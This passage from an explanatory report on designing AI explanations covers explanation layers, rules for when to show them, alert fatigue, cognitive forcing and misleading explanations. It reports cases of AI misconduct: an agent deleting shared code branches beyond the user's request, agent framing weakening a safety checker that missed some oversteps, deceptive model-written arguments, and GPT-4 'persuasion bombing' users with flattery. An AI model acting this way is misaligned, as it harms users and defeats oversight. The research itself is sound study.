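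Nearly a quarter of the people who chose the plain meter preferred it because they believed that it took the whole text into account, while the coloured version analysed only single words. In fact, both versions used the same model, which analysed only single words. The colours let people see this and notice particular mistakes. One participant found that the program had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant, which the plain meter would not have shown.

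Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students found the colours confusing. They expected a text with more green words than red to get a positive rating, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Others objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of "I" to low mood. One student still had questions after seeing the colours, pointed at the button again and asked for "bullet points to tell me why it works".

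In response to that request, Springer and Whittaker proposed a sequence of progressive disclosure, which they did not test. The program would first show only the rating. One press of the button would add a sentence on how the program works, and the next would add the few words that had most affected the rating. Further presses would reveal the remaining words and then details of the model and its data. Users would see only as much as they asked for, and each press would signal that the user wants more detail.

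They also suggested that simplified feedback may help people at first, because it hides possible errors while they form a working idea of the system. That might be harmless in a mood meter, but it would be bad for a loan officer's screen. The meter was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so people who lost confidence when they saw its mistakes were learning something true about it. Their companion paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), found that detail helped people who had no idea how the program worked but undermined the confidence of people who thought they understood it, because they fixed on its flaws. They concluded that programs should explain mainly when something seems wrong to the user. But a loan officer who doesn't notice that a label is wrong has the greatest need to see the flaw, and under this rule would usually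 get no explanation.

Layers can still work if the top one includes facts the officer can check. "Account balance $4,000, statement from March" is hardly longer than "Account balance too low", but it gives her something to compare with the file, and she would notice at once if the file contained a statement from June. The weights, the past cases and the description of the model can go behind a button, because few officers could spot an error in them.

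### Only in chosen cases

If explanations appear only in some cases, the system needs a rule for choosing those cases. One option is to show an explanation when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. The loan officer, for example, might see explanations only for scores between 40 and 60, which are close to the cut-off of 50.

Under a disagreement rule, the explanation appears only when the officer's verdict differs from the AI's, so she has to record hers first. This suits people because disagreement is one of the main reasons they want an explanation. But if she and the AI make the same mistake, no explanation appears. Bansal and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI should sometimes show reasons to doubt its answer even when it agrees with the person, starting with a summary of the evidence for other answers.

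Under a stakes rule, an explanation appears when a mistake would be serious enough. A bank might show one for every loan above $20,000. This has an advantage over a rule based on the AI's confidence, because the bank knows the size of the loan for certain, whereas the AI's confidence can be wrong.

An invented example shows how much a confidence rule can save. It applies the earlier inequality for when reading is worthwhile, with the same values. The AI is right 80 percent of the time. Reading an explanation exposes half of the AI's errors but also leads the officer to reject 5 percent of its correct labels. Each mistake costs $10, and each explanation takes $0.50 of her time. Of 1,000 applications, the system flags 200 as uncertain, and half of those labels are wrong. It is confident about the other 800, of which 12.5 percent are wrong, so each group contains 100 errors.

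| Policy | Errors caught | Right labels rejected | Cost of reading | Net gain | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain none | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | 200 |
| Explain all 1,000 | 100 | 40 | $500 | $100 | 140 |
| Explain the 200 uncertain | 50 | 5 | $100 | $350 | 155 |

Explaining only the uncertain labels gains three and a half times as much as explaining all of them. With these values, reading one explanation gains 5.5*e* − 1 dollars, where *e* is the share of labels in the group that are wrong. Reading therefore produces a net gain only when more than about 18 percent of the labels are wrong. The uncertain group's error rate is far above 18 percent and the confident group's is below it, so also explaining the 800 confident labels loses $250.

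Explaining everything leaves 140 wrong decisions, compared with 155 under the selective policy. The selective policy comes out ahead only because it saves $400 of the officer's time, as the last column shows. The bank keeps that saving, while some of the 15 additional mistakes harm applicants.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

The rule also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the bank's system loses its link to the account records and keeps scoring people from old statements, as confidently as before. Of the same 200 errors, perhaps 180 would now be among the confident labels and only 20 among the uncertain ones. Explaining only the uncertain cases would then lose $90, because the officer would read 180 explanations of correct labels to find 20 wrong ones. Explaining everything would still gain $100. Since the rule shows no explanations for confident labels,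 nobody would see the old statements behind the other 180 errors.

Confident errors can also occur without a breakdown like this. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, each set of 50 reviews included one confident error. A bank could guard against them by also explaining a random sample of confident labels. In the original example, explaining 40 of the 800 would cost about $12.50, and over several months the bank could tell from the officers' corrections whether confident errors were becoming more common.

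Explanations of the confident labels would also be worth reading if every mistake cost $30 instead of $10, since the break-even point is about $27. This holds only because the officer is ten times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. If more than ten in eleven confident labels were right, reading the explanations would not be worthwhile for a loan of any size, because rejecting right labels would lose more money than catching errors saved.

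### Explaining two answers when the AI is unsure

Bansal and colleagues tested adaptive highlighting, which marked the words supporting the AI's answer and added those supporting the other answer only when the AI was unsure. In one case, the AI wrongly judged a book review to be positive, with 62.7 percent confidence. The screen marked the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another, so a reader who might have stopped at the praise could also see the complaint.

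The model's raw confidence figures were a poor guide to its accuracy, so the researchers corrected them using separate data. They then set the threshold at the median, about 89 percent for both kinds of review. The rule did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate. However, on beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw the version with passages chosen by hand by a researcher found the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence figure.

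Bansal and colleagues offer two possible reasons why accuracy did not improve. People still had to find the AI's confident mistakes without help, and when they doubted an answer, they still had to work out the right one. The loan example avoids the second problem by assuming that the officer rejects wrong labels far more often than right ones. If an explanation only made her suspicious, so that she rejected half of all uncertain labels, right or wrong, she would catch 50 errors but introduce 50 new ones, and the bank would lose the $100 it spent on her reading time.

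Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the confidence figure, 27 percent described a fixed cut-off of their own, mostly between 80 and 100 percent, below which they distrusted the AI. A system that explains a label only when confidence falls below a set threshold might encourage this habit, because officers would soon learn that a label without an explanation has high confidence.

### Rules learned from data

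A designer can also have a program choose when to help. Buçinca and colleagues used their records of the 142 people who chose exercise plans. Each question had come with no help, a reason alone, a suggestion with a reason, or a button that revealed both. The researchers sorted the questions into 64 situations according to the topic, the person's need for cognition, their starting knowledge, their performance on the topic so far, and whether the AI was right. They then found the best kind of help for each situation using reinforcement learning, which estimates from past results how well each action works in each situation.

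They tested the resulting rules on 316 people and then on 964 more. In both experiments, people who got help chosen for accuracy did significantly better than people who always saw a suggestion with a reason. In the larger experiment, they also did better than people who got a random mix, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Participants in that experiment with a low need for cognition got 77 percent of the questions right with an AI that was right on 73 percent, so they did better with the AI than it would have done alone.

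A bank could not expect gains like these, because the researchers had told the program whether the AI was right on each question, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. With only two exercise plans to choose from, a system with that information could have switched plans whenever its suggestion was wrong and been right every time. A working system would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty, and would again miss errors made with high confidence.

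The program mostly learned to show the AI's suggestion and reason when the AI was right, and to withhold help when the AI was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, it sometimes offered the button instead. This worked about as well as giving no help, apparently because they seldom pressed the button and so seldom saw the bad advice.

Helping people learn was harder. Buçinca and colleagues trained the program to improve how well people later did without help, but its rules improved learning for only one group in the first experiment, and the improvement did not recur in the second. In that second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from reasons shown without a suggestion than from a suggestion with a reason. However, wrong advice also misled them more often when they saw only reasons, probably because they had thought about the reasons and found them plausible.

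A more recent experiment on adaptive support used no explanations. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. For some of them, an AI agent removed some of the available moves at each step, and the player chose from the rest. These players did about 30 percent better than people who played alone, and slightly over 2 percent better than the AI agent. They didn't need to understand the AI or judge when to trust it. But the method only works when there are several actions to choose from. A loan officer can only approve or refuse, so a system that removed one of those options would make the decision for her.

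## How should skipping work, and when should it be made harder?

Users should be able to skip most explanations easily and find them again later. Making someone stop and think is worthwhile mainly when a mistake would be hard to undo or would hurt someone else. These interruptions also have to be rare, because people soon stop reading prompts that appear all day. Designs that force people to think first have reduced overreliance in some experiments, but they have rarely made decisions more accurate overall.

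### Five ways to skip

The loan officer can skip the chart behind a "high risk" label in at least five ways:

| Way to skip | What it costs her | Getting the explanation back | What a record of it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll past an open chart | A moment on each file | Scroll up | The chart was on her screen |
| Leave a panel closed | Nothing | One click | She did not read it |
| Dismiss a pop-up | An interruption and a click on each file | Possible only if the screen keeps a link | She closed it, and how soon |
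| Turn explanations off for a class of decisions, such as loans under $5,000 | One visit to the settings | She has to remember the setting | She made one choice on one day |
| Let the system decide | Her chance to catch errors | Possible only if the system saves its reasons | She did not review the file |

If a bank officer never opened the explanation panel, the log shows that she didn't read the explanation, but it can't show that she read one she did open. The time the panel was open helps a little, since nobody reads a paragraph in one second, but she might have spent a full minute on the phone. A bank that must convince an auditor that its officers review the labels may be tempted to have the chart open automatically on every file. The log would then show an explanation beside every decision, even though the officers might read no more than before.

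The last two ways to skip are riskier because one click covers hundreds of future decisions. If the officer turns off explanations for small loans in March, when the system is working well, she won't see the old statement dates in June, when the system's link to the account records fails. The bank could make the setting expire after a few months or whenever it changes the model. It should also save each explanation with the decision. Otherwise, if the bank updates the model in May, someone who later reopens an April file might get a chart that describes the new model. These are inferences from how the controls work, and none of the experiments below tested them.

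### Why people stop reading prompts

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Hospitals have measured something like it for years in how doctors respond to prescribing software that warns them about dangerous combinations of drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 percent of the 7,098 such alerts they received in 2020.

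The reasons doctors gave make that figure harder to interpret. The most common, at 33 percent, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27.1 percent said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in about six out of ten overrides, the doctor said they would follow the alert's advice. They may have done so, in which case the override rate exaggerates how much advice they ignored. Or they may have picked whichever reason closed the box fastest. We can't tell which without a record of what happened to the patients.

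Clinicians seem to pay less attention to each alert when they get more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which doctors' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert during a patient's visit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding false alarms can become automatic, so that clinicians miss the true ones. Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the severe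 ones, and suppressing alerts that a doctor always ignores. So far, these remedies have proved feasible only at single sites.

Computer users treat security warnings in much the same way. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people pay less attention to a warning as it recurs, though changing its appearance slows the decline. People were also more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted a task, and much less likely to disregard one that came at a better moment. In another experiment, designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. Making a warning harder to skip can therefore work, but people may get used to that too if it happens often.

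### Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent that can act on a user's computer raises the same problem, with more at stake. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts. The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

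To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation or ordinary tiredness could explain this drop.

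The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers who were. Even so, catching one dangerous command in seven is a very poor result for a safeguard that interrupts people dozens of times a day.

Sixty-two percent of users had already either used a mode that bypasses the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. People who are interrupted too often remove all the prompts, including the few that would have mattered.

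Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39 percent of them. In a plan, the agent describes what it will do before it starts. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user asked for. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment,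 including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that they had refused.

Anthropic removed the agent's own account of why an action is safe from the checking model's input, so that it could not lead the checker to a bad decision. When the input included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the checker became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. People who read an agent's reasons also risk being swayed by its framing.

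The automatic check does not replace careful human review. An earlier version missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real cases where the agent overstepped, usually because it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that someone who reviews every action carefully may be worse off with the check, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

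### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing was used in medicine before it was used with AI, for example in checklists and pauses where a doctor has to rule out another diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it on people using an AI.

The analysis covered 199 participants, who looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would cut the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

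Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs delayed the suggestion and explanation. In the first, people waited 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image. In the second, they gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Each participant tried two designs from the wider experiment, with 12 scored meals in each.

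| | No AI | AI, shown at once | AI, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 percent. For the full answer, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw the suggestion at once, so they must have been less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient for roughly 67 percent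 of those meals, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay to an answer-first screen. A delay also has a practical drawback, because officers would have good reason to resent it if they learned that the system was not actually processing anything.

In the experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they did not find the task harder. They also had slightly less trust in the system and were slightly less willing to use it, though these differences could have been chance. Other researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most. The experiment supports this only with a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked a system less did better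 when it was wrong. The extra effort could have made them like the system less, but so could noticing its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with a high and a low need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent in the high group. The rise from 3 to 6 percent in the low group was not significant. On the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group. The people most likely to accept an answer without thinking may therefore benefit less from forcing, but mainly when the task has several steps.

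### Where forcing did not help

Raees and Papangelis find mixed results across methods and count cognitive forcing among the few with positive effects on reliance. The evidence for it looks weaker outside the food task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Vejandla and others (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

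The kind of mistake may explain the difference. In the food task, the error was visible in the photo, and people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time. Bias is harder to see because each recommendation may look reasonable and the pattern shows only across many patients. This suggests that extra thinking helps when people can see something that could reveal the mistake. The inference rests on two quite different experiments, but it agrees with the maze studies, in which explanations helped when people could see the error.

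Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental-health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When a similarly biased system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased. The loan officer's screen could similarly report that a balance is unusually low without labelling the applicant "high risk", though the experiment did not test loan decisions.

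Forcing can also make people reject good advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photos showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In three experiments, they compared advice shown immediately with advice on request, similarity scores on request, and advice shown only when it contradicted the person's own answer. People followed the advice more when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. They followed similarity scores less when they had asked for them, and were also less likely to follow advice that contradicted an answer they had already given.

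None of the three designs improved overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but leads to more underreliance. Underreliance is a serious problem with an AI this accurate, because it was wrong on only 3 of every 40 pairs and people had far more chances to reject a right answer than a wrong one. If a design makes someone reject one more wrong answer and one more right one, their accuracy doesn't improve.

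### Questions, warnings and partial answers

Newer experiments have asked people questions instead of making them wait. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed. A third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

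People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than those who answered no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was lower with the assumption questions than with no questions, so this result is unsettled. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

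Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested ways to help people resist a chatbot's manipulation and found that a plain warning worked at least as well as one that required a written reply. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards a particular choice. Participants who got no help followed its steering 71.7 percent of the time. A warning shown at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the others. The result gives designers no reason to require a written reply, although with only 30 people in each group, a small benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

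Withholding part of the answer has also had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by de Jong and others (2025) in which people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw the complete solution did better still. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite work in which people judged arguments more accurately when the AI posed its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback. A question takes no longer to read than a statement, so it may add friction while taking little of the user's time.

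### When to make skipping harder

The strongest reason for letting people skip freely is that it saves time. As a rough illustration, suppose a 30-second delay reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, the average for the three forcing designs in the food experiment. Over 100 decisions, the delay adds 50 minutes. If the AI is wrong on 25 of them, the delay prevents four wrong acceptances, or one per 12.5 minutes of delay. If the AI is wrong on only five, it prevents an average of 0.8, or less than one per hour of delay. This calculation leaves out the correct advice that the delay would also lead people to reject.

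People who answer for a decision also have some claim to choose how they reach it. An officer who has compared the balance with the file doesn't need a screen that makes her prove she did. After 500 files, she may also no longer need the paragraph on how the score works, but the details of each applicant are still new to her. She should be able to hide that paragraph permanently while the balance and its date stay in view.

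However, Ibrahim and colleagues note that an interface without any friction can itself suggest that checking is unnecessary. Four circumstances justify making skipping harder, although no experiment described here has tested them as a set of rules:

- **The action is irreversible.** A mistake that someone can undo tomorrow doesn't need a warning today. It is often better to add an undo button than a prompt, because the button still works when nobody was paying attention.
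- **Somebody else bears the harm.** People can take risks with their own time and money, but an officer who skips an explanation takes a risk with the applicant's. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* draws the line here. He lets the agent work without approval on all his own code, but reviews each item himself when it comments on a colleague's.
- **The AI is unsure.** As with selective display, a pause is more likely to catch an error in these cases but gives no protection against confident mistakes.
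- **The user has a reason not to know.** Chan's loan officers avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination, and more so when they earned a bonus for repaid loans. A compulsory click would probably do little here, since someone who prefers not to know can click without reading.

Adding friction also won't help users catch a mistake if the screen shows nothing that could expose it. In that case, it would be better to add the missing evidence or have someone else review the decision.

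### A film, a loan and a folder of files

These criteria lead to different controls in each case. The table separates what researchers or developers have tested from what is only inferred.

| Case | Control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Film | One click hides all explanations, and a small "Why this?" link remains | Inferred |
| Loan | The officer gives her verdict before seeing the label | Tested on food and faces, with less overreliance but no overall gain |
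| Loan | Only for scores near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest | Inferred |
| Loan | Somebody without a repayment bonus checks how gender and race affect the scores | Inferred from Chan's experiment |
| Agent | An automatic check handles routine actions | Tested by Anthropic on programming commands |
| Agent | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | Inferred |
| Agent | The user confirms a permanent deletion from a list of the files | Inferred |

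None of the four reasons for friction applies to a film recommendation, so the service has no grounds for interrupting the viewer.

A loan refusal harms someone other than the officer and may be hard to reverse. It makes sense to have her answer first on files near the cut-off, where her judgement is most likely to matter. If she had to do this on all thirty files, she might enter quick guesses just to reveal the label. The random sample lets the bank see how often she disagrees with the system when it is confident. She shouldn't have to write a justification each time she skips the chart because, judging by the hospital records, she would soon reuse a standard phrase. The bank also shouldn't rely on her to discover discrimination by opening a panel, because she can't check the whole system for bias from a single file. The bank can do that check once itself.

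The agent's explanations should be the hardest to skip, but only for a few actions. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A prompt that showed the raw command would have looked like many others that the user had approved that day. A better prompt would appear only for deletions that nobody can undo. It would list the branches, their location on the shared server and who last worked on each, so that the user could spot a colleague's name before agreeing.

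## How can an explanation mislead or manipulate?

An explanation misleads when it makes people more willing to accept an output without helping them tell whether the output is right. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) distinguishes dark patterns, which are deliberately deceptive designs, from explanations that cause harm without anyone intending to manipulate. The overreliance in the experiments described earlier was unintended. A bank that tries several letters and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints falls somewhere between the two, and the applicant can't tell from her letter how the bank chose it.

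### Reasons with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason more than to its content. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and others asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let them go first. They gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed without a reason, 94 percent with the real one and 93 percent with the empty one. When the favour was larger, at twenty pages, the empty reason did not work as well as the real one.

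Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

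| Out of ten people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were tiny and everyone had a background in IT, so the table only suggests an effect. The supposedly empty text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have swayed them more than the form of the sentence did.

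In other experiments, explanations didn't always persuade people. All three formats that Chakraborty and colleagues tested in their egg-cooking task did raise scores on a trust questionnaire, but they gave people a good reason for trust by telling them how to correct the AI's settings. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that choose actions from stored beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long or complicated. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and participants leaned towards their own intuitions. An empty reason is probably most persuasive when it is short and the reader has no strong opinion,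 so it may persuade a loan officer with thirty files more easily than an applicant who has been refused.

### How a true-looking account can hide discrimination

An organisation can also choose an explanation because people will approve of it. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that such an explanation can match a model's decisions almost perfectly and still hide the inputs people would object to.

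Correlations between inputs make this possible. In an invented example, 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and its model refuses exactly those 200. Most of the minority, 190 people, live in the east of the city, and so do 10 of the other 800 applicants. The bank wants a description of the model that doesn't mention ethnicity:

1. It removes ethnicity from the inputs that the description may use.
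2. It searches the remaining inputs for the rule that best reproduces the model's decisions, and finds "Refuse applicants from the east."
3. It counts how often the rule and the model agree. Both refuse the 190 minority applicants in the east, and both approve the 790 other applicants who live elsewhere. They agree on 980 of the 1,000 cases.

The bank can then truthfully report that its explanation matches the model 98 percent of the time. Researchers call this figure fidelity:

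fidelity = 1 − share of cases where the explanation and the model give different answers

If everyone in the minority lived in the east and nobody else did, the explanation would have 100 percent fidelity and still list the wrong input. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this using a model with one forbidden and one acceptable input that always have the same value. The explanation lists the acceptable input even though the model uses the forbidden one, and their outputs always match. More generally, a misleading explanation exists if a model without the forbidden inputs can closely approximate the original, and a short list of acceptable rules can approximate that second model.

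They tested the effect on law students, using a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They asked 47 students which inputs such a model should use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but left out jail terms and missed court dates, along with three sets of rules that imitated it. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

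| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with both | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the approved inputs | Left out | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9 and 88 percent is too wide to be due to chance. The researchers had also warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning didn't keep students from being misled.

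Someone with access to the model can expose the trick, but an applicant with only a single letter can't. In the bank example, an auditor could take a refused minority applicant from the east and change only her address. Under the rule, she should now be approved, but the model refuses her again. The auditor could also look at the 20 cases where the rule and the model disagree. The model refused all ten minority applicants who lived outside the east and approved all ten other applicants, who lived in the east. The rule's fidelity of 98 percent hides this because ethnicity and address predict the same decision in most cases. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

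### Arguments for false claims

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any claim, including a false one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an argument does more harm than a wrong verdict alone. They had GPT-3, an early language model, complete the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for news headlines. After checking the results, they kept 28 headlines, each with an honest and a deceptive explanation.

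The 589 American participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw the explanation. One false headline announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care. The deceptive explanation supported it by describing a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

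| Effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations added to the harm, but a verdict without an explanation accounted for more than two-thirds of it. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues, who had not planned this comparison in advance, suggest that this is because false claims are more novel and emotional. Honest explanations may also have had less room to change ratings, because someone who already doubts a false headline has little to revise.

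People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is. The bus tour explanation is invalid because a tour could take place without any event called "Abort-a-Palooza". For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, so an invalid argument may be enough to make people doubt something true. Danry and colleagues propose teaching people to spot invalid arguments. That would help with the bus tour, but a valid argument can start from an invented fact, which people would discover only by checking it.

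The results showed no protection from two other likely defences. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly harder to deceive. People who thought they knew a lot about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation.

Even careful researchers can mix up honest and deceptive explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, presents the claim that an aircraft's black box is painted matte black as an example of an honest explanation. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the explanation labelled deceptive correctly states. The example comes from a set of trivia questions that the 2025 results leave out.

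In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found similar results with a newer model. They showed 205 people 10 right and 30 wrong answers to questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, each with an explanation by a language model. In about 65 percent of cases, people said they had based their trust mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with averages of 4.53 and 4.59 out of 7. When people relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

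The first comparison probably slightly overstates how gullible people are. Someone who spotted a mistake would tend to credit their own knowledge, so many successful checks aren't counted among the judgments based on the explanation. Participants also rated their trust without having to act on the answers. Still, the explanations in those cases barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People trusted the wrong answers most on medium and hard questions, where they are least able to judge for themselves.

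### When a chatbot defends its answer

An officer who doubts a written explanation might ask the chatbot to justify it. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Walsh describes what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 of their prompts.

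When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model's replies first offered statistics to support it. When they pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and promises of care but kept the same conclusion. Later replies mixed claims of credibility, logical argument and friendly language. One blamed the user for not supplying any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They recommend checking answers outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise them.

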